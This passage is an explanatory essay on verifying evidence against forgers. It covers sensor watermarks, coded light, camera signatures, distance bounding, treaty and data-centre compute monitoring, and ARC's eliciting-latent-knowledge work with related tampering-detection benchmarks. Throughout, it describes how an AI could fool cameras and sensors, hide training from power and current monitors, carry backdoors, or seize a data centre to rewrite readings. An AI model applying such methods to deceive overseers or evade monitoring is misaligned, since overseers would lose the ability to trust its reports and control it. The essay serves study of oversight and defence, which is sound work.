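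Suppose b = 1, the disturbance has variance 1 and the watermark has variance 0.5. Replayed readings contain an old watermark instead of the current one. Subtracting the current watermark therefore leaves the old one in place and adds the current one's variance, so what remains has variance 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The table also shows two forgers that simulate the plant without knowing the watermark, each using a different size of made-up disturbance.

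| Readings | Test 1 (should be 1) | Test 2 (should be 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.5 |
| Replayed | 2 | 1.5 |
| Simulated, disturbance 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Simulated, disturbance 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A simulating forger can pass either test but not both, because the first requires a disturbance of 0.5 and the second requires 1.5.

A cleverer forger would start from the true readings and distort them slightly. It can use them to work out the sum of the watermark and disturbance terms, b e(t) + w(t+1), but not how much each contributes. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, because of this, if the reports pass both tests in the long run, the average squared distortion that the sensor has added to the disturbance is zero. If the plant is also stable, meaning that a lies between −1 and 1, the average squared difference between reported and true readings is also zero. This holds even if every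 sensor is compromised and they all work together.

Detecting a replay quickly requires a watermark strong enough to disturb the plant. In the worked case, about a hundred readings are usually enough to tell a variance of 1 from a variance of 2, but under a simple control rule the watermark raises the variance of the pressure by half. A watermark with a tenth of that variance would disturb the plant much less, but a replay would then leave a variance of 1.1, and telling that from 1 reliably takes thousands of readings. An attack that does its damage within minutes may be over by then.

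### What the watermark assumes

The most important assumption is that the forger can't learn e(t) before it has to report the next reading. If it can, it can put the right watermark into its simulation and pass both tests. The proof also needs an honest controller, a secure network, and a plant whose behaviour the controller knows well. The basic version covers only linear systems with noise that follows a bell curve. Real plants don't fit this description exactly, and if the model of the plant is slightly wrong, the controller may raise false alarms or have to loosen its tests.

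Satchidanandan and Kumar cite Stuxnet as a motivation, but their method might not have stopped it. The attack code had taken over the controller and sat between its program and the valves. If that program had added a watermark, the attack code could have read it from the outgoing commands. A separate, uninfected device would have needed to add the watermark and check for it.

The same condition applies to an AI. As with random numbers in cryptography, the check depends on the number staying secret. While it does, the check is at worst fallible. An AI can read the number if it has broken into the controller or if its owners have put it in charge of the controller.

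### Coded light

Video can carry a watermark of this kind if the verifier controls the lights. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) add a very subtle coded flicker to the lamps in a room. The flicker looks like ordinary noise to a viewer, and any camera in the room records it, no matter who owns the camera.

In simplified form, the brightness of one point in the video is

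y(t) = B + c(t) L + noise

where B is the steady brightness, c(t) is the code, and L is how much light from the coded lamp reaches that point. Someone who knows c(t) can compare it with the video over many frames and recover L for every point. The result is a rough second picture of the scene, lit only by that lamp. TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes* explains that these hidden pictures also carry the time, and that edited parts of a video fail to match them. With several coded lamps, a forger has to make a fake that fits a separate picture for each.

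Michael and colleagues start from the problem that forgers can study as much authentic video as anyone else. Their method gives the verifier a secret code that forgers can't learn from old footage. As with e(t), the protection ends if a forger gets the code. Because the code is in the light, a forger who is present or has genuine footage can try to estimate it, so the method works best against forgers who lack the time or data to do that.

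The method suits a press conference or a courtroom, where the organiser controls the lights, but a recruiter can't install lamps in an applicant's home. The products mentioned earlier that flash colours from the applicant's screen are a coarse substitute, but they send the colours to the applicant's own computer, where a program can read them and add them to a generated face.

### What a camera's signature proves

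News organisations have mostly chosen to have the camera sign each picture instead. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera holds a private key and a *certificate*, a statement from a trusted issuer that the matching public key belongs to an approved camera. According to Nikon's manual, the signed record can include the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system, first for newsrooms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, that also adds trusted timestamps and tracks a picture's later history.

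A camera's digital signature protects evidence only after the camera signs it, so it can't rule out a photo of a screen. The software between the image sensor and the signing key may also have faults. Coded light tests whether the scene in a video matches the light that was in the room.

Nikon brought its Authenticity Service to the Z6III camera with a software update on August 27, 2025 (Nikon, 2025). On September 4 it confirmed a problem, after the photographer Adam Horshack had got a certified camera to sign a picture taken by an uncertified one. He then had the certified camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* shows the image and reproduces Nikon's email to its customers. The cryptography was intact and the signature genuine, so an online C2PA checker accepted the image.

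Nikon suspended the service. About two weeks after confirming the problem, it told customers it would invalidate all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension. Credentials on pictures signed in that period could no longer prove where the pictures came from. This affected genuine pictures too, because a verifier could not tell from the signature which ones the flaw had affected.

Revocation also works only if verifiers check for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites kept accepting the forged images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its headline.

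A valid signature is decent evidence that a picture is genuine if a would-be forger has no certified camera and no way into one, but poor evidence if the forger has such a camera and knows of a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't. AI systems are getting better at finding software flaws, so forged pictures with valid signatures may become more common, even though the signatures themselves remain secure.

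### Timing a reply

One limit that no forger can get around is the speed of light. In *distance bounding*, the verifier sends a random challenge and times the reply. If the round trip takes t seconds, whatever replied is at most

d = ct / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the device within 1,500 kilometres, and a reply within 100 nanoseconds puts it within 15 metres. A device can seem farther away than it is by waiting, but it can't seem nearer unless it guesses the reply before the challenge arrives. To rule out lucky guesses, the verifier repeats the exchange. If each reply is a single bit, a forger has about a one in a million chance of guessing 20 in a row.

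A government could time a chip's signed replies to check that an exported AI chip is still in the country that bought it. Over that distance, the few microseconds the chip takes to compute a signature don't matter, since each adds only 150 metres to the maximum distance calculated. Slow networks matter more, because they make a chip look farther away than it is. The check shows only that something with the right key is nearby. If the owner can copy the key out of the chip, a cheap computer can stay in the country and answer while the chip is moved to another.

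One timed reply gives a maximum distance, and working out an exact position requires several verifiers. Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that colluding parties can defeat any such scheme if it uses only classical messages, there is no secret key at the claimed position, and there is no limit on what the forgers can store.

The simplest case is a straight road with a verifier at each end and someone who claims to be at a point between them. The verifiers time their messages to reach that point at the same moment, and the correct reply depends on both messages. One forger stands ten metres to the left of the point and another ten metres to the right. Each copies the message from the verifier on its side and sends the copy to the other. Each forger then has both messages at exactly the moment when an honest reply from the claimed point would pass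 it, so it can send the correct reply to the verifier on its side on time, although nobody is at the claimed point.

Chandran and colleagues also found that position checks can work if the verifiers broadcast more data than the forgers can store. Otherwise the checks need a secret or a guarantee that the forger works alone. An AI that can run copies of itself on computers in several places could easily use those copies as accomplices.

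### Instruments on the other side's territory

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed treaties that each would have to verify inside the other's borders. In a simplified account by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Americans saw promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while the Soviets saw verifying military activities without disarmament as amounting to espionage.

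Suppose one country, the monitor, buries a seismometer on the territory of another, the host, to detect nuclear tests. The monitor worries that the host will replace the readings with harmless ones. Encrypting the readings would make that harder, but then the host couldn't check whether the instrument was also sending military secrets. If the instrument instead sends the readings unencrypted, along with a code that only the monitor's key can produce, the host can read them. But the monitor could then invent a nuclear test and produce a valid code for it, and a third country couldn't tell which of the two was cheating.

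Gustavus Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, described a solution that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had developed over nearly two decades. It chains two or more authentication channels, each belonging to a different party. Every party can read all the data at all times and has to trust only the part of the system it contributed. All the parties would have to cooperate to produce an undetectable forgery, so an outside arbiter can believe a record that both the host and the monitor have authenticated.

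Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but it protects the data only between the instrument and the people who read it. He assumed from the start that the measuring system was sound. If the host muffled a seismometer, its misleading readings would still pass chained authentication. Signed photos have the same gap, since a photo of a screen can carry a valid signature.

Arms control has usually filled that gap with physical security and inspections. A draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists some precedents. Nuclear safeguards use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. Under the START I treaty, the two sides shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment and format information needed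 to interpret it.

### Inside the data centre

The draft treaty would apply such methods to AI chips. Companies could keep using the chips to run existing AI services (*inference*), but not for dangerous *training*, which makes new and more capable models. The same chips do both jobs, so a verifier has to find out what they are computing. The forger here is the data centre's operator, normally a company or a state, but an AI that had taken over running the data centre would have the same access to the evidence.

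Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They describe the layers as largely independent, which helps protect against common-cause failure, where one event defeats several safeguards at once. They expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until much more research is done.

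Features in the chip would give the clearest view. The chip could log what it runs and sign the log, a form of attestation. But the operator holds the chip, and the verifier may not trust its manufacturer. Baker and colleagues add that insecure chips may need replacing, and estimate that replacing 4 million of them would cost about $120 billion.

External devices avoid some of these problems but bring back the one Simmons worked on, because an operator will suspect a foreign sensor of spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design. The operator could scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and limit what they transmit. The verifier could use its own suppliers and put the devices in cases that show any tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors install their own cameras in data centres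 and point them at the chips, mainly to make sure nobody adds, removes or modifies any.

### Hashing everything that leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap that no one has yet built. It would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world and hash all the data that passes. The verifier would receive only the hashes. It would later pick some at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared computation and check that it produces the same output.

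The hashes keep the operator from changing its story afterwards, and the verifier doesn't have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1%, 3,200 checks catch one 96% of the time, no matter how much traffic there is.

The design needs no processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a light beam, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them. As in Simmons's scheme, each side trusts only what it can check or has supplied itself, but part of that trust now depends on how light behaves in glass.

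The tap makes it hard to send the results of a forbidden computation out over the tapped links, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the computation. Someone still has to watch the building for other cables, radios and people with hard drives. Rerunning AI computations exactly is also difficult.

### What a perfect power meter leaves open

Every computation uses energy, so a power meter outside the chip looks like an excellent witness. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work it would rule out, assuming that the meter is perfect and nobody can forge its readings. They model power as

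P(t) = r(t) F(t) + P₀(t)

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is overhead such as idling and cooling. The verifier sees only P, and the operator influences all the terms on the right.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, and found that the highest figure was about 25 times the lowest. The difference depended mostly on the precision of the numbers, but energy use varied by a factor of two even within one number format. The same power reading could therefore come from declared work that used a lot of energy, or from declared work that used less energy with hidden work running beside it.

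Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do if it spent all its time on the declared kind of work. In the worst case, β is 1.16. The declared work then takes 42% of the machine's time, and the hidden work takes the other 58% in a number format that runs twice as fast (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). Real hardware may not be able to reach this upper limit. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41, so the true figure for this chip is probably between the two.

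An authentic, accurate meter reading can thus be weak evidence, because honest and dishonest operators can produce the same reading, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The verifier can address this by learning more about the declared work. In the most restrictive case considered, where the verifier can, among other things, rerun that work under the observed operating conditions, β falls to 0.059.

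### Reading the pattern instead of the total

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) got a much better result from a different kind of electrical measurement. He clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 AI chip and sampled the current almost 200,000 times a second. A program learned what the permitted work looked like in five-second stretches of this signal, without being given any examples of AI training, and flagged anything different.

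It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within 3 seconds. The calculation used for the 600 clean attempts on a liveness check puts the miss rate here below about 1.6%, if the episodes were independent and future attempts resemble them.

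The two studies are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The power study used only total energy and let the operator use any trick that is physically possible. The current study used the detailed pattern, which contains far more information, but its operator did not adapt the disguises to the detector, as a capable AI in charge of the hardware probably would. It also tested only one chip running a small model.

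False alarms would be a problem on a large scale. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but the rate would have to be thousands of times lower before inspectors could follow up every alarm.

The check also depends on a reference recording that the program uses to recognize permitted work, and the verifier has to make this recording on the operator's own hardware. Kimpson found that if the recording omits a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises so many false alarms that the verifier would know something was wrong. When the recording left out idle time, for instance, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training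 and raise no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have no such warning.

The verifier can test for this by running some training itself and checking whether the monitor flags it. In one silent failure, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, so this test would have exposed the problem. But when training made up 5% of one part of the reference, the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training while missing one disguised kind completely. Controlling the chip during the recording is probably safest, because the operator then can't add anything.

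### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these devices watch chips that the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort goes into monitoring known facilities. They expect the search for hidden ones to fail first as dangerous models take fewer chips to train. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Most of the other chips have a known owner, but hundreds of thousands to millions do not.

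## What if the AI knows the sensors are fooled and the overseer does not?

Secret watermarks and tamper-proof cases protect sensors against attacks that people have anticipated, but an AI that plans better than its overseers may find others. To choose such an attack, it has to predict what the sensors will show afterwards, so its calculations contain information that the overseers lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to extract that information. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

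### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by running the locks, alarms and other machinery in combinations too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and generates the footage it expects next. Another part, the *planner*, tries many series of actions on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

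Scoring plans by their predicted footage works as long as the diamond is safe whenever the footage shows it is. But the planner gives the same score to stopping a thief and to hanging a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, because the predicted footage is the same. If hanging the picture is easier, a thorough search may well find that plan first, even if the planner has no goal of deceiving anyone.

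Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is a good idea but don't want to depend on it. A good enough planner might fool all the cameras, and they think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They would rather get the information from the predictor, which could not predict what a covered camera will show unless something in its calculations represented the cover. So they add a third part, the *reporter*, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If the reporter were honest, the overseers could reject any plan that got a "no", even if they had no idea how the tampering worked.

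### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter has to learn from examples with known answers, which can come from cases simple enough for people to be sure about. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is crude and obvious. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

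Two very different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* searches that record for the diamond and reports where it is. A *human simulator* ignores the record and works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions.

| What happened | Can people tell? | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
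|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera perfectly fooled | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, and in both rows the two reporters give the same answers. Training works by reducing the *loss*, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the right ones. Both reporters have the same loss, so training on this data does not favor the honest one. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator has a lower loss than the honest reporter because it reproduces their mistakes.

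If the video is convincing, a human simulator will say the diamond is there whether or not it is. Its answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an overseer who has just watched the video learns nothing from the answer. A planner that starts using that answer to choose plans will be as likely to fool the cameras as it was before.

Nobody knew which reporter ordinary training would produce. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that it would be the honest one, but they wanted a method that works even in the worst case. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a possible situation where it produces a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, however unlikely it is. An overseer who only needs a method that usually works can give these counterexamples less weight.

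In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in payouts, including 32 full prizes, but also a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One of the cleverer proposals was to penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly between similar situations. In one example, a thief raises a screen with a fake picture on it in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames and a viewer can no longer notice it. At that point the human simulator's answer flips from "no" to "yes", while the direct translator's stays the same. This would expose the simulator if similar situations always looked similar inside the predictor. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where adding "not" changes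 the meaning greatly while barely changing the text. The direct translator's answers could then change suddenly too.

Another popular proposal was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The direct translator should help more, since it passes on facts that aren't in the video. But a dishonest reporter could hide the same information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

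### More sensors, later experiments and near misses

Paul Christiano discussed four more practical ideas in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, all of which try to confront the AI with evidence that its tampering did not account for.

The overseer could install extra microphones or cameras, never ask the AI to predict their readings, and show those readings to the people who label the training examples. The labelers will then catch more tampering. But the human simulator can adapt by estimating what all the sensors will show and what a person would conclude from the full set. The AI might spot the extra sensors or infer where they are from what the overseer has done in the past, and a guess is good enough where it can't be sure.

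The second idea is to ask about hypothetical sensors, which the AI can't spot because they don't exist. The overseer installs sensors at random for a while, and a model learns to predict a sensor's reading from its description. She can then ask the model about any number of sensors that she never built. But every sensor in the training data was real. If the model can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something strange has happened to the data, and its prediction could be anything. A more basic problem is that if the AI looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, it would have tampered with the hypothetical sensor too, so the correct prediction is a false reading.

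The overseer could instead investigate after the AI has acted. Another AI might design an experiment for her, such as building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. This won't work if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the experiment. An AI that proposes experiments to reveal tampering could also propose ones that tamper with the evidence, which would make a vault look robbed when it hadn't been.

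Perhaps exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it from scratch. The overseer could then call a vault suspicious if a short series of actions can reveal something wrong. Christiano made up some numbers to show how this could backfire. Suppose an AI that tampers for 10N + 100 steps leaves a state that takes N steps to undo.

| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to expose it |
|---|---|
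| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |

By the same formula, making an untouched vault look suspicious takes at least 100 steps, the minimum for any tampering. The light tampering in the first row stands out. After 1,100 steps, the robbed vault looks about as clean as one with no tampering. After 2,100 steps it looks cleaner, so an overseer who picked the cleanest-looking vault would pick the one with the most tampering.

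The fourth idea is to compare a plan with slightly changed versions of it. A device that shows the camera a false diamond could just as easily show it something impossible, which anyone would notice. So if a small change to a plan leads to obvious tampering, the original plan is suspect, even if nobody understands it. In Christiano's counterexample, the AI's first action is to install a device that cuts the power to the AI's motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a certain hash. Changing any of those actions stops the AI instead of revealing a false image, so the overseer has no obvious tampering to compare with the original plan.

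Christiano claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The self-destructing plan seems far-fetched. The problem with held-out sensors seems much more realistic, because an AI with access to a company's purchase records could easily find out about new cameras.

### Empty vaults in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to test this problem on real language models. It introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all look good even when the outcome is bad.

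| Dataset | What the measurements show | What the verifier wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness and printed name of a vault's contents | Is the diamond in the vault? |
| Stories | What an auditor finds on a bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | Did the AI in the story earn its target profit? |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has three features | Did the original text meet a certain condition? |
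| Functions | Whether a piece of code passes its test cases | Is the code correct? |

In the simplest example from the function dataset, a program that should add x and y returns 2x instead. It passes both of its tests because they check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The diamond dataset consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber change the contents of a vault. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the contents, so all three measurements look good. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements look good because the diamond is there.

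Each dataset has a *trusted set* of easy cases, where the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted set*, where they may be wrong. In the untrusted part of the diamond training data, one in five vaults with three positive measurements was empty. A language model first learned to predict the measurements, as ARC's predictor does. The task was then to turn this model into a detector of fake positives without using the true answer for any untrusted case.

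Most of the techniques use a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the language model as input. The most successful technique relied on failed tampering, where one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't. The verifier can spot this disagreement without knowing whether the diamond is really there. The probe learns to separate these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. If it does so by learning what tampering looks like inside the model, it should also recognise tampering that succeeded.

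In what Roger and colleagues called *dirtiness probing*, a second probe learned to distinguish trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted cases, on the theory that fake positives are more unusual than real ones. A third technique, *exclusion fine-tuning*, retrained the model to predict whether all the measurements would look good, but left out the untrusted cases where they all did. Without those cases, training did less to link the model's overall prediction to signs of tampering.

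The scores measure how well each detector distinguished real positives from fake ones, on the same scale as the face-swap detector's, where guessing gives 0.5. On the diamond data, the probe for inconsistency scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues also used unlabelled scores alone to set a threshold for each of the two probes, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The actual rates were 3.8% and 3.5%.

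These numbers are encouraging, but the other datasets were harder. The probe for inconsistency did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on the text properties. No method beat the baselines on the functions. Roger and colleagues point out that a function can fail some of its tests through an innocent mistake, so inconsistent measurements are poor evidence of tampering in that dataset.

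Roger and colleagues also found a way to break their best technique. In one version of the stories, they added a note that stated whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether he would see evidence of tampering. The probe then did badly. They suggest that it had learned to answer "Would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "Is there any tampering?", which would make it an experimental example of the human simulator. Some detectors did much better on this version, scoring 0.9 to 0.95, when the researchers trained the whole model from scratch and not just a probe.

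The biggest limitation is that people and GPT-4 wrote the fakes in advance, without trying to beat the detectors. A planner that repeatedly searched for plans the detector accepts would seek out the fakes that the detector misses, so the 3.8% forging rate in this test is weak evidence about the rate against such a planner.

### Asking for a stricter judge

In a more recent attempt, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) change how the model learns by labeling every training example with a description of its judge, including the judge's weaknesses. When they put the model to use, they tell it that the judge is better than any in training. They hope the model will have learned how answers depend on the judge and will use what it knows to satisfy a very good one.

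In one experiment, a small language model had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition as correct or incorrect. It earned 1 point for catching a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one. A label indicated how easily the judge could be swayed. When the label indicated a judge who couldn't be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed.

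A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. The labels raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the share was 82.0% before any of this training.

The method is motivated by ELK, but the addition task leaves out the hardest part of ELK. During training, honesty already earned more whenever agreeing with a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. In the vault, no judge in the training data can reward an honest report of tampering that nobody can detect. A human simulator could also respond to the label by simulating a more perceptive human, who would still be wrong about a perfectly fooled camera.

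### Looking for the usual reason

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center turned to the idea that a verifier could check whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, rather than whether it is there. Christiano explains this idea, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

A diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames. The video still looks the same, but now it does so because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. If the predictor predicts the swap, its calculations should differ from the normal ones. A verifier could therefore use cases without tampering to find an explanation for why the predictor usually predicts a diamond on camera, and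 then test whether that explanation still holds for a new plan.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to define tampering or give examples of it. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it may flag a good plan simply for being unusual. This version looks for unusual processing inside the model. Christiano suggests backdoors as a test case. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and a good detector should detect that the trigger makes the model produce its output through a different internal process.

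Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly if the question mentioned someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned someone like "Bob". They then tested whether detectors given easy Alice questions could pick out the Bob cases among hard ones. Of the methods with a reported average, the best scored 0.936 on a model from Mistral but only 0.791 on one from Meta. That method also had access to the unlabelled hard questions. No detector worked on every model and task. Earlier tests had used only the two names, so detectors could do well just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, detection became harder on most tasks.

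These detectors measured how far the numbers inside a model were from their usual range, but did not use an explanation of why the model normally gave the answers it did. So the uneven results are evidence against simple versions of the idea, but weaker evidence about the version ARC had in mind, which nobody yet knows how to build.

### Numbers that pass for primes

Even a perfect understanding of the usual reason might not be enough. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano worries that a result could come from either of two completely different processes, with no practical way to tell which. His closest example comes from number theory.

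Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime. One picks a smaller number a and divides aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

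Primes and numbers like 561 pass for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so it always meets this condition. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, and it meets the condition by coincidence, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

In the analogy, passing the test stands for a good camera picture, a prime for a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number for a fooled camera. Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone who tests random numbers may never find one. But someone who searches for a number that passes and also has a property rare among primes may find mostly Carmichael numbers. A planner does the same kind of search when it looks for plans that look good on camera and are also easy to carry out.

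The Miller–Rabin test can distinguish primes from composite numbers, such as 561, that pass Fermat's test. It does this by checking intermediate results. If n is prime, the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Calculating the remainder of 2⁵⁶⁰ divided by 561 by repeated squaring gives 67 at one step, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 isn't prime. But people used Fermat's test for a long time before anyone found such a method in the 1970s, and nothing in Fermat's test shows how to improve it. A training process might likewise find a predictor that works and never find the extra test that would reveal tampering.

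In that case the predictor would not "know" in any useful sense that the camera was fooled. No training method could produce an honest reporter, and studying the model's internals wouldn't help. Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. However, he had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knew how to tell apart. Even if the general rule is false, it could still hold for diamonds and cameras.

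### ARC's work in 2026

Testing whether the usual explanation applies requires having one, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent much of its time on whether good explanations exist at all. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a conjecture about this for reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. In a circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs at random, each of these has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should do so. A circuit with no such inputs would be astonishing. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such inputs has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that almost no random circuit has one.

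*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's current programme, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly on hold. Nobody has been able to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the researcher says they have no idea how it would work. ARC now hopes to watch a model during training, record structure as it appears, and use it to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. The estimate would depend on how the model works, so good behaviour in tests would not be enough to produce a low one.

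Christiano came back in 2026 to lead ARC. In *returning to arc* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes explanations would help people train models on the causes of good readings and not just on the readings, but ARC hasn't worked on that much lately, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. David Matolcsi, who spent a little over a year at ARC, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical.

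### Are there enough good measurements?

If nobody can get the truth out of the predictor, the overseer has to fall back on sensors that are hard to fool. In the same Alignment Research Center post that discusses prime numbers, Christiano thinks this could work for quite a while. People can install many sensors and pay experts to attack them, and other AI systems can help. The overseer can also be very strict, since she only has to decide whether a record might be the result of tampering. He finds it hard to imagine how a human rebellion could succeed today without leaving a trace.

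He has two reasons for not relying on it. Sensor readings are stored as files in a data centre, so an AI that seized the data centre could rewrite every reading at once. He also dislikes the idea of a world where the most capable AI systems would tamper with the sensors if they could, and are stopped only by the balance of physical power.

Roger and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that for many tasks it is enough to measure concrete results within days. For example, an AI that runs a power station might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the meters. Several meters, fuel records and cameras would be reliable if nobody tampered with them, so a good tampering detector would solve most of the problem. They expect this approach to cover nearly all ordinary oversight of concrete questions that people understand. The measurements would come too late to prevent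 a single disastrous action, unless the AI's own predictions of them were reliable enough to check beforehand.

But the argument assumes that the right measurements exist. An overseer can measure a power station thoroughly and still miss what its AI does elsewhere, for instance to stop anyone from shutting the station down. That may be tolerable if the AI can reach little beyond the station and would need many visible steps to get further. Many of the tasks people most want to give AI are also much harder to measure than electricity. A company can't check within a week whether a ten-year strategy is sound, and more sensors won't help. Roger and colleagues concede this for research on AI safety, where it may be impossible to recognise good work until someone has solved the whole problem. Until then, overseers would have to read the research and judge its quality themselves.

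## Is human judgment forgeable too?

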